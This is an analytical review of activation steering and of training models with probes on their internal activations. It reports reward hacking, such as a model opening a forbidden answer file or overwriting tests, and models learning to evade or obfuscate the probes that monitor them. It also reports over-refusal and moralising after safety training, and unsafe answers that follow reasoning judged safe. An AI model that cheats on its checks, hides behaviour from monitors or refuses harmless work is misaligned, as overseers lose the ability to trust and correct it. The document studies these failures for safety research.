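Li and colleagues then steered three small open-weight models. For each principle k, they averaged the activations for unsafe and safe responses and took the direction from the first average to the second as the vector vₖ. Their method, adaptive multi-principle steering, adds only the vectors that seem relevant to the prompt:

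h′ = h + α · (sum of vₖ over every principle where h is closer to the unsafe average)

The table shows the number of unsafe cases before and after steering on about 2,000 new prompts from the same collections, and on another 2,000 from other collections.

| Model and prompts | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, same collections | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| R1-Distill 7B, same collections | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
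| MiMo 7B, same collections | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, other collections | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
| R1-Distill 7B, other collections | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo 7B, other collections | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Steering reduced every count, but by different proportions. On the first set of prompts, MiMo's unsafe reasoning fell by 77 per cent and its unsafe answers by only 24 per cent. After steering, it gave 161 unsafe answers but wrote 54 unsafe chains of thought, so at least 107 unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges considered safe. A deployer who relied on the chain of thought to detect harmful answers would have missed those cases.

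The loss of general ability also varied between models. The average score on three tests of reasoning, maths and knowledge fell from 74.4 to 72.7 per cent for the 7B distilled model, from 55.2 to 49.6 for the 1.5B distilled model and from 63 to 54.4 for MiMo. MiMo's score on GSM8K alone fell by 13 points.

How the method achieves its effect is unclear. Li and colleagues add the vectors once, at the output of the last layer, when the model has finished processing the prompt. By then every layer has stored its keys and values for the prompt, so on this description the addition can directly change only the first token of the response, and any later effect must follow from that token. A different first token can lead a model towards a refusal, but a deployer might achieve the same by writing the opening words of the response. The paper reports no comparison with that approach or with a written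 safety instruction.

Steering for longer was less reliable. In a small test with 20 prompts per setting, Li and colleagues added the vectors over the first eight generated tokens instead. The 1.5B model became less safe than it was without steering. The judge scored the 7B model as much safer, but the researchers read its responses and found repetitive or off-topic text, which the judge had counted as safe because it contained nothing harmful.

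## Training the change into the model

A developer can use a behaviour's internal pattern to train a model rather than steer it, and any ordinary inference server can then run the trained model at full speed. The change may also carry over to tasks the model wasn't trained on.

The drawback is that the developer can no longer adjust the strength of the change. Goodfire has still moved towards training changes into the model with Silico. Its staff wrote most of the research on these methods, and the company has a commercial interest in the results.

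### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Fine-tuning can change a model's personality as well as its skills. Suppose the support firm fine-tunes its assistant on answers from its best staff, who solve problems well but flatter customers. The model will probably learn both habits. Preventative steering, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, adds a flattery vector to the activations during training. The steered model already flatters, so training should shift the weights less toward flattery. The firm then removes the vector before deploying the model.

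In an invented example, the staff's answers correspond to a flattery reading of 3, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own reading by 2. If the software adds 2 during training, the total already matches the answers, and the model's own reading stays at 1. If it adds 3, the total is too high, so training lowers the model's own reading to 0, and the finished model flatters less than it did at the start.

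The vector is a persona vector, a difference in means for a personality trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, software can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait.

In the Goodfire paper *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this method on traits they had planted by rewriting 5 per cent of the training data. The traits included overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. The goblin data led the model to mention goblins in half its answers to one set of test prompts. Steering towards a trait during training substantially reduced how often the finished model showed it, though the effect varied between traits.

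### Inspecting the data before training

Preventative steering is useful only if the developer knows which trait to prevent. Bhalla and colleagues therefore searched the data, before training started, for unwanted behaviours that the model could learn from it. They studied preference training, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and the model becomes more likely to give the chosen kind. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a widely used open dataset.

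Their software runs an SAE on both responses and groups features that tend to be active together. It also groups examples whose responses involve similar concepts. For each pairing of an example group with a feature group, it computes:

Δ = mean(u inside the example group) − mean(u outside it)

u measures how much more the features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. The subtraction corrects for differences across the whole dataset, such as chosen responses that may be longer and so activate more features. The software keeps a result only if Δ has the same sign in both halves of the data. A person can then read the examples behind each result it keeps.

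After training the model, Bhalla and colleagues found that their predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how its features changed. A second version of the method, for finding lessons tied to one kind of prompt, accounted for only 58 per cent, probably because many of those prompts make up about 0.1 per cent of the data.

Both figures come from prompts in the training dataset, so they may overstate how well the method predicts behaviour elsewhere. But some predictions also held on separate tests. The inspection had found examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model did worse on standard tests of its safeguards. The method also flagged made-up links in answers on sensitive topics, and these became more common.

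The support firm could start with a much simpler check, which is to compare the word counts of the answers its staff prefer and the ones they reject. If the preferred answers are longer, training on them would probably make the assistant wordier.

### Blocking an unwanted lesson

Once developers have found an unwanted lesson, they have several ways to block it:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or the individual tokens, that carry the trait.
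- Inoculation prompting asks for the trait during training, so that the model connects it with the request. The developer leaves the request out afterwards.
- Preventative steering adds the trait's vector during training.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.

Bhalla and colleagues describe all four as ways of "explaining away" the trait. Their starting point is the ideal result of training a model on a reward while keeping it close to its original behaviour:

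p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

- p_old and p_new are the probabilities of a response y before and after training.
- r is the reward.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

In an invented example, two answers are equally likely before training. The plain one has a reward of 1 and the flattering one has a reward of 2. With β = 1, training raises the flattering answer's probability to 73 per cent. Reward shaping replaces r with r − λs, where s is a probe's score for flattery and λ is the strength of the correction. If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, λ = 1 keeps the flattering answer's probability at 50 per cent, and λ = 2 lowers it to 27 per cent.

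In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, reward shaping was also the most reliable way to repair the safeguards that Dolci had weakened. It generally made the models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing more harmless ones. Inoculation prompts brought no consistent improvement.

Steering was harder to get right. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal by steering against it while the model learned from the chosen responses, so that the weights would have to compensate. Afterwards the refusal vector had less effect on the model, perhaps because the model had learned to bypass the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, because the steering accounted for the refusals in them and the weights did not have to learn that refusals are bad.

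Traits that occur together are hard to separate with any of these methods. Attempts to stop the model from picking up one formatting habit, such as bold text, also made other habits, such as emojis and tables, less common. Using SAE features made the change narrower but also weaker. On average, the best method reduced each of four habits tied to particular prompts, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically reliable.

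### A lesson that no single example shows

Inspecting individual examples does not help if the pattern a model learns is spread across the whole dataset. Goodfire's *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 5 November 2026) examines such a case in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Preference training made the open model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon its answer to a factual question when the user just called it wrong. Yet a language model that checked the training data judged fewer than 1 per cent of the examples sycophantic, and more of these were rejected responses than chosen ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly.

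The source of the responses may explain this. Most chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion weights, and most rejected ones came from a model with 0.6 billion. The larger model is over ten times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and OLMo may have learned the general difference between the two models.

To prevent this, Fel and colleagues distinguish between representing a concept and relying on it. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on it. Their most successful method penalises reliance:

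penalty = λ · mean of [(g · v)(h · v)]²

The vector v is the sycophancy direction, h is the activation, and g is the gradient of the model's preference for the chosen response. The dot product h · v measures how much sycophancy is present, and g · v measures how much the preference would change if there were more of it. The penalty is λ times the square of the product of these two values. If h · v were 3 and g · v were 0.5, their product would be 1.5 and the penalty would be 2.25λ. The penalty is zero if either value is zero.

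With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept most of its gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Preventative steering with the same vector worked moderately well. Reward shaping, filtering and inoculation prompts did no better than lowering the learning rate, which limits sycophancy only by making the model learn less overall.

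### Features as rewards

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes during training, which is expensive when someone has to check facts. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, a Goodfire paper of February 2026, used probes for this, with the aim of reducing hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The process has four steps:

1. One probe locates the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is made up.
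2. If that probability is high, the software asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. A reward probe scores the reply. Withdrawals and corrections have separate probes.
4. Training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, graded the probes' training examples, using web search to check the claims. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training. The final reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance, so an unreadable reply gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly.

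Prasad and colleagues report 58 per cent fewer hallucinations, with no loss on standard benchmarks. This figure covers the whole system, which runs the probes while the model answers and picks the best of 32 candidate replies for each flagged claim. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer mistakes by itself. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved what it wrote next, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

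A deployer who used only the new weights would therefore get about a sixth of the reported reduction. The rest depends on access to activations at run time, which training was supposed to make unnecessary.

Scoring each reply with a probe during the model's training cost about 90 times less than having Gemini grade it. The developer still has to pay for Gemini to grade the examples used to train the probes.

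### Penalising a model for opening the answer file

Fel and colleagues used a similar reward to discourage cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. The exact number was in a file, which they instructed the model not to open. The model could also succeed honestly, by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The reward was 0.8 + 0.2/n for a solution on attempt n and zero for a failure.

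With these rewards alone, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten training updates. To stop this, the researchers used a probe trained to distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. They took the probe's highest reading M in each run, compared it with the other runs in a group of 32, and adjusted the reward r:

r′ = r − λ(M − mean of M) / (standard deviation of M)

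The strength λ was at most 0.4. In a hypothetical case with λ at 0.4, a run that cheats earns 1 and has a reading 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its reward falls to 0.4. An honest run that needs two attempts earns 0.9, but its reading is half a standard deviation below the mean, which raises its reward to 1.1, so training now favours the honest run.

The penalty nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly by the end. The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file. They did no further training on chess.

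| Training on the number puzzles | Opened the chess file | Solved the chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary rewards | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty based on the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty based on a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

This is the best evidence that a trained change can generalise, but the two tasks are very similar, since in both the model can cheat by using a forbidden file. The result is weaker evidence that the change would extend to subtler forms of cheating.

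The models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems according to Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel told TIME he expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, but his paper leaves open whether the method works at that scale. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who studies the internals of language models, said the method "could be a breakthrough", depending partly on whether the gains justify the human work needed to find and interpret the patterns.

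### Whether the model learns to evade the probe

The main objection to training on internal signals is that the model may keep the behaviour and learn to hide it from the probe. Booth reports that this risk has made the practice taboo among some researchers.

Fel replies that a pattern that has moved is not necessarily lost, because developers can recalibrate the probe. His paper supports this for the number puzzles. The original probe started with a balanced accuracy of 98 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When training could adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score, accuracy fell to 57 per cent. When the score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. In every case, a newly trained linear probe reached 97 to 98 per cent.

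The recalibrated probes read the trained model's activations on text that the original model had written. They showed that the trained model still represented the difference between forbidden and permitted actions, but they did not test whether a probe would detect a new way of cheating that the model had developed. Recalibration also requires labelled examples, which a developer cannot produce without some other way to recognise the hidden behaviour.

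Recalibrating during training can make things worse. Fel and colleagues repeatedly found and removed the direction of an unwanted concept in a small artificial network. When they did this often, the network stopped representing the concept as a direction but still used it. It had begun to store the product of the concept, x, and another quantity, c. Suppose x and c can each be 1 or −1, and the activations contain the pair (c, xc). When x = 1, the pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and when x = −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both sets average to (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, but multiplying the two numbers in a pair gives x. In the experiment, a non-linear probe recovered the concept almost perfectly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that models may store concepts in other ways that are hard to detect.

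An independent test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) had less encouraging results. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a probe detected cheating. Most of the ten runs still ended in cheating. The model first found ways to cheat that the probe had missed from the start. Later its activations also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score.

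*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found changes that evaded the probe when training could act on the probe's score directly. Wong and colleagues also saw them with a penalty that affected only the reward, so keeping training from acting on the score directly does not fully prevent evasion.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but encouraged more evasion. At the strongest setting, 40 per cent of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them stopped the activations from drifting away from the probe, but the model could still learn the kinds of cheating the probe missed.

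A probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty. Simulated detectors that were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because their errors were random and gave the model no pattern to exploit. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a small model's performance collapsed when they added an almost perfect probe for correct answers to its reward.

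Goodfire's puzzles may have been an easier case because the model could learn an honest method that almost always worked, whereas Qwen3-4B initially solved only about a fifth of the programming problems. When Wong and colleagues added easier problems, fewer runs ended in cheating, even without a probe. On a medical task, they had the probe flag more answers, discarded the flagged answers and used easier questions, which reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without any reward for it. On a biography-writing task where the model made up facts, the same changes helped little with a probe, but a stronger language model acting as judge suppressed the fabrication.

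Goodfire's other safeguard is to read activations from a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did. Training cannot change the copy, but the trained model can still learn to write text that produces wrong readings from it. The LessWrong post *ai 177 part 2 wish you were here* accepts that a frozen copy is better, but argues that the model would learn to do this with enough training.

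Fel and colleagues saw something similar when they used a frozen copy to make two models less harmful. Harmfulness scores on one test fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, and the original probe kept most of its accuracy. However, the models refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests. With longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored well because they contained nothing harmful.

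### Where a simple check is enough

A developer who can detect the unwanted behaviour in the output may not need a probe. In a small experiment, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was trained on arithmetic with a faulty reward program. The program accepted a wrong answer given in the prompt, and within about five updates the model copied that answer every time. A probe on the finished answers detected the copying almost perfectly, but comparing each answer with the number in the prompt caught every case. The probe did little better than guessing before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

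Reading activations may also have been unnecessary for Goodfire's puzzles, since a log of the model's actions shows whether it opened the file. Fel and colleagues tried removing the runs in which the model cheated, which worked in only one of three attempts. They did not compare the probe-based penalty with an equally strong one based on the log, so their experiment does not show that reading activations was necessary.

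The support firm can train the model to stay within 120 words by counting words and lowering the reward for longer answers. It would also need a way to measure whether the shorter answers are true and solve the customer's problem. A probe could do this with little compute, but given Wong and colleagues' results on made-up facts, the firm should compare it with a language model acting as judge before relying on the probe.

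## Testing whether steering works and what else it changes

Before customers see steered answers, the support firm should be able to answer four questions:

- Do the answers get shorter on average?
- How many of them get longer instead?
- Does the text stay coherent?
- What changes besides length?

### When the average hits the target

In an invented test, the firm takes 200 old customer questions and has the assistant answer each one with and without steering. With steering, 150 answers are 140 words shorter and 50 are 20 words longer. The average change is:

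(150 × (−140) + 50 × 20) / 200 = −100 words

The average therefore falls from 220 words to the firm's target of 120, but a quarter of the answers get longer. If every answer was originally 220 words long, 150 customers now get 80 words, 50 get 240, and none gets 120. A higher steering strength would probably push both groups further from the target.

The average would be the same if the vector had shortened every answer by 100 words, so the firm has to look at the change for each question. It can then check what the 50 longer answers have in common. If most of them are about installation, the firm could add installation questions to the examples used to compute the vector, or turn steering off for those questions.

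Some of the 50 answers may also have grown longer by chance, because a model that samples its tokens rarely writes the same answer twice. If the length of repeated answers to one question has a standard deviation of 30 words, the difference between one steered and one unsteered answer has a standard deviation of about 42 words even when the vector does nothing. An extra 20 words is therefore weak evidence that the vector had an effect. Averaging nine steered and nine unsteered answers per question reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 14 words. The share of answers that grow is also uncertain with only 200 questions, since 50 out of 200 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 31 per cent.

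### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were by their own account the first to analyse how steering varies from one input to the next. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. The researchers used 40 sets of questions, many of them about an assistant's personality and opinions, and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. The vectors were differences in means, and the researchers measured the model's leaning towards the behaviour as:

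m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

The researchers calculated m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the input's steerability. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of the intended effect, and they call the input anti-steerable.

All 40 behaviours had some anti-steerable inputs, and in several sets they made up almost half. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all.

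The model always computes the same logits for the same prompt, so these results contain no sampling noise. However, m can change without changing which answer is more likely. If the logits are 1 for the matching answer and 3 for the other, the model gives the matching answer 12 per cent of the time. If steering changes them to 2 and 2.5, m rises from −2 to −0.5 and the model gives the matching answer 38 per cent of the time. That counts as successful steering, although the other answer is still more likely. Likewise, a user wouldn't necessarily notice anything wrong with the answer to an anti-steerable input.

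Part of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the behaviour. Some vectors worked much better when the matching answer was labelled (A), and others when it was labelled (B), even though the training examples used both labels equally often for the matching answer. The firm might similarly find that its vector shortens paragraphs but not numbered lists, despite being built from equal numbers of both.

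Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that responded well to steering with the original prompt mostly still did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This is a problem because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do. The firm should at least build and test its vector with the system prompt that its assistant will use.

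### Which examples produce a reliable vector

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict such failures. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering shifted the model's responses the wrong way on about a third of the test inputs. The share ranged from 3 per cent for the most reliable behaviours to 50 per cent for the least reliable.

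Agreement among the training pairs was one useful predictor of how well steering worked. Behaviours whose pairs agreed more had stronger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. In an invented example, one set of three pairs gives the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another gives (4, 0), (−1, 3) and (3, −3). Both sets average to (2, 0), so they produce the same steering vector. But the cosine similarities between the differences and the vector are 1, 0.89 and 0.89 in the first set, and 1, −0.32 and 0.71 in the second. The pairs in the second set agree less, and one of their differences points away from the vector.

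Reliability was also higher when the two groups of activations lay further apart along the vector, relative to their spread. The researchers measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (standard deviation within the groups)

Suppose brevity readings average 3 for short answers and 1 for long ones. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If it is 2 instead, d′ is 1, and a cut-off halfway between the means would misclassify about 31 per cent of the answers, assuming normally distributed readings.

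The firm can calculate both numbers from activations it has already recorded, before it generates any steered text. Low values would be a reason to rebuild the examples or choose another method.

Collecting more examples of the same kind may make a vector more consistent from one sample to the next without making it more reliable. Vectors that Braun and colleagues built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples differed widely. With 200 to 500 examples, repeated draws gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Yet the vectors that failed on up to half their inputs came from 250 examples each.

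Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures to a constant vector being too simple to match how the model represents some behaviours. The two predictors are consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one method on one model from 2023. Braun and colleagues expect similar results for other methods that add a constant vector, but are unsure about methods that transform the activations more flexibly.

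### Results that do not carry over to other models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, many more than the original studies had used. The models had between 1.5 and 70 billion weights.

DoLa, the first of the three, aims to make answers more factual by comparing a token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier one. If "Paris" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and "London" from 0.4 to 0.5 (invented figures), DoLa prefers "Paris", because its probability grew fourfold. The researchers tested it on ten models. Llama 1 7B, from the only model family tested in the original study, improved from 26 to 32 per cent on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. Pythia improved by 3 points, five models did not change, and three got worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44 to 39 per cent.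 In the models the researchers examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to start rising at the same layer, so comparing layers revealed little about which was right.

Da Silva and colleagues also found a mistake in how the original study scored DoLa. The study added up raw scores over several tokens without first converting them into probabilities, which can favour or penalise longer answers. DoLa had appeared to raise Llama 1's score on a second measure of truthfulness from 41 to 64 per cent, but with correct scoring the result was 52 per cent.

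The other two methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. A model that sees "hot: cold, big: small" can infer that it should give opposites. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) on such prompts. Researchers add it to the model's activations when the prompt has no examples. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read the examples, and it replaces the activation for a new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues tested 11 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and single-word translation.

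The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which a vector recovered a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in its prompt.

| Accuracy recovered | Function vectors, original settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
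| All of it | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The researchers used the test results to choose the best settings, so a deployer who must choose settings beforehand would probably get worse results. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with 13 billion weights or more. The researchers also compared the models' architectures, including the number of layers, but found no pattern that explained why a method worked on one model and failed on another.

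These results are weaker evidence about the firm's vector than the number of models suggests, because none of the three methods is meant to change a style such as brevity. DoLa alters the final probabilities and leaves the activations alone, so it is not steering in the sense used here. Function and task vectors do change activations, but they are meant to make a model perform a task with a one-word answer. The study is good evidence that success on one or two models doesn't guarantee success on another, but it gives no estimate of how often a behaviour vector would fail after the firm switches models.

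### Checking that the text stays coherent

Software can screen large numbers of steered answers for gibberish by measuring their perplexity with the unsteered model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the unsteered model gives each token of the answer. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4.

Low perplexity does not always mean good text. An assistant that keeps repeating "Restart the router" becomes very predictable, so its perplexity falls. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, therefore used two limits. Steering could raise perplexity by at most 20 per cent, and at least 30 per cent of the content had to be free of repetition. They looked for the widest range of steering strengths at which every sampled answer met both limits. On Gemma 3 4B, the width of this range varied by up to a factor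 of 7.5 between behaviours, so a strength that is safe for one vector can be far too high for another.

A model that keeps replying "I cannot answer" has low perplexity, just as a fluent model does. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) therefore measures fluency only on neutral requests, which a model has no reason to refuse.

Neither measure can detect the failure in Goodfire's pirate experiment, where the text stayed fluent but the facts became wrong. Standard tests of knowledge and maths can detect some of this damage, provided the unsteered model does well enough on them. In Goyal and Daumé's study, Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K before any steering, mainly because it ignored the required answer format. Its score could not fall, so the researchers regraded the answers more leniently and found that steering had done no harm. The firm would learn more from a test on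 its own products, such as 100 questions about router settings with known answers.

### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method is specific if it changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé divide this into three parts:

- *General specificity* means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity* means that behaviours closely related to the target stay the same.
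- *Robust specificity* means that those related behaviours still stay the same under unusual or hostile conditions.

They reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included a measure of fluency or general performance, and two included at least a partial test of a related behaviour. None included a test of whether a related behaviour held up under changed conditions.

Goyal and Daumé then ran all three kinds of test on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared five ways of finding a vector, including difference in means and a linear probe, each using 256 examples.

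One experiment tested whether a vector could make models follow a supplied text even when it contradicts their training data, as a company's assistant should when it receives a help article with a question. The researchers gave the models questions with altered texts. In one text, the winner of the 1994 college basketball championship was changed from Arkansas to Duke, and the vector was meant to make the models answer "Duke".

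To test control specificity, the researchers asked the questions without any text and checked whether the models still gave the original answers. To test robust specificity, they supplied a text that was related but irrelevant, such as one about the winner in 1996. A good model should still give the original answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering with a difference in means.

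| Model | Altered text | No text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 → 52 | 49 → 48 | 46 → 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 → 80 | 42 → 40 | 25 → 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52 → 62 | 32 → 27 | 22 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55 → 69 | 18 → 20 | 14 → 1 |

Steering worked as intended on all four models and changed little when there was no text. But with an irrelevant text, the steered models did much worse than they had without steering. The vector had apparently made them rely more on any text, whether or not it answered the question. The other four methods had the same weakness. The researchers scored these answers against the known ones, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

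The second experiment tried to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Steering with a difference in means raised the share of these requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 84 to 92 per cent. Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 97 to 93 per cent. When a jailbreak came before the request, the score fell much further, from 55 to 27 per cent.

Steering left general abilities mostly intact in both experiments. The main exception was a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more likely, which lowered Qwen's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 62 to 33 per cent in the refusal experiment.

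Goyal and Daumé tried to protect the related behaviour by including examples of it in the training data, such as harmful requests followed by refusals. In the refusal experiment, vectors built without these extra examples did about as well on all three kinds of test as those built with them.

For the support firm, the most important related behaviour is probably completeness. A shorter answer should still contain every step and warning the customer needs. To test robustness, the firm would use messages that differ from the tidy examples used to build the vector, such as an angry complaint about three faults at once or a question that comes with the wrong help article.

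### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Goyal and Daumé chose which related behaviours to test, which works only if the tester can guess what steering might affect. In a broader test in August 2026, Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, from coding and tutoring habits to empathy and refusal, and measured how steering each one changed all the others. They used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with steering vectors computed from averaged contrasts.

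Between 47 and 52 of the 67 vectors, depending on the model, significantly changed the behaviour they were meant to change. For each vector, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each strength. Across all the vectors, this came to about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

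For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a line to the scores at the different strengths. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ · Mᵢⱼ

- Mᵢⱼ is the slope of the line, averaged over the prompts.
- wᵢ is the width of the range of strengths at which behaviour i's vector leaves the text coherent.

If the score for giving examples falls by 0.2 points for every unit of brevity steering, and the usable range is 4 units wide, the side effect is −0.8 points. The slopes for all the pairs form the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each behaviour that might change.

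Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on the other in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs, so it typically changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, though a few on the smallest model were larger than 1 point. As a check, the researchers steered in random directions, which changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

About 64 per cent of the variance in the matrix came from a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which is the dimension the support firm wants to change. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90. A briefer assistant might therefore stop suggesting what to try next if a restart doesn't fix the router. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which more concise assistants seemed less expert.

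Most of the side effects seem to be changes in content. The judge may give short answers lower scores, but the researchers estimated that differences in length could explain no more than 19 per cent of the matrix.

The judge's scores are the weakest part of the study. A second language model agreed closely with the judge on the answers that both had scored (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the authors rated 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between the author's ratings and the judge's scores reached the planned minimum of 0.70 for only four behaviours, which did not include initiative or giving examples. This human check was also not fully independent, because the author had started from ratings drafted by a language model.

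### Forecasting side effects

Testing even one vector this way takes 1,920 steered answers, each scored on 67 behaviours, so Ong and colleagues looked for a way to predict side effects without steering. A common shortcut is to check how much the steering vectors for two behaviours overlap.

Cosine similarity was a poor guide to side effects in the finished text. It explained at most 19 per cent of their variance, and the best refinement of it explained 23 per cent. One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects.

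Their own method has three steps:

1. Record activations while the unsteered model writes 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers, and have the judge score the answers.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the steering layer from those at the steering layer. For each behaviour j, also train a linear probe rⱼ on the later activations to predict the judge's score.
3. Multiply the steering vector vᵢ by W and take the dot product with the probe:

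forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brevity vector is (1, 0) and the friendliness probe is (0.4, −0.8). Their dot product is 0.4, which suggests that brevity makes the answers friendlier. But if W turns the brevity vector into (0.5, 1) by the later layer, the dot product there is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.8 = −0.6, and the answers should become less friendly.

The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had left out when setting it up. They included only target behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, which left 37 to 46 per model. In the tenth of cases with the strongest forecasts, the method was right 68 to 78 per cent of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58 per cent of cases.

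In the paper's appendix, plain cosine similarity does almost as well on the same task, at 66 to 75 per cent, and the difference could be chance. The new method was better at ranking side effects over a whole profile, and it also covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists. Still, the abstract's claim of "substantially higher accuracy than simple baselines" is too strong when it comes to predicting the direction of the strongest effects.

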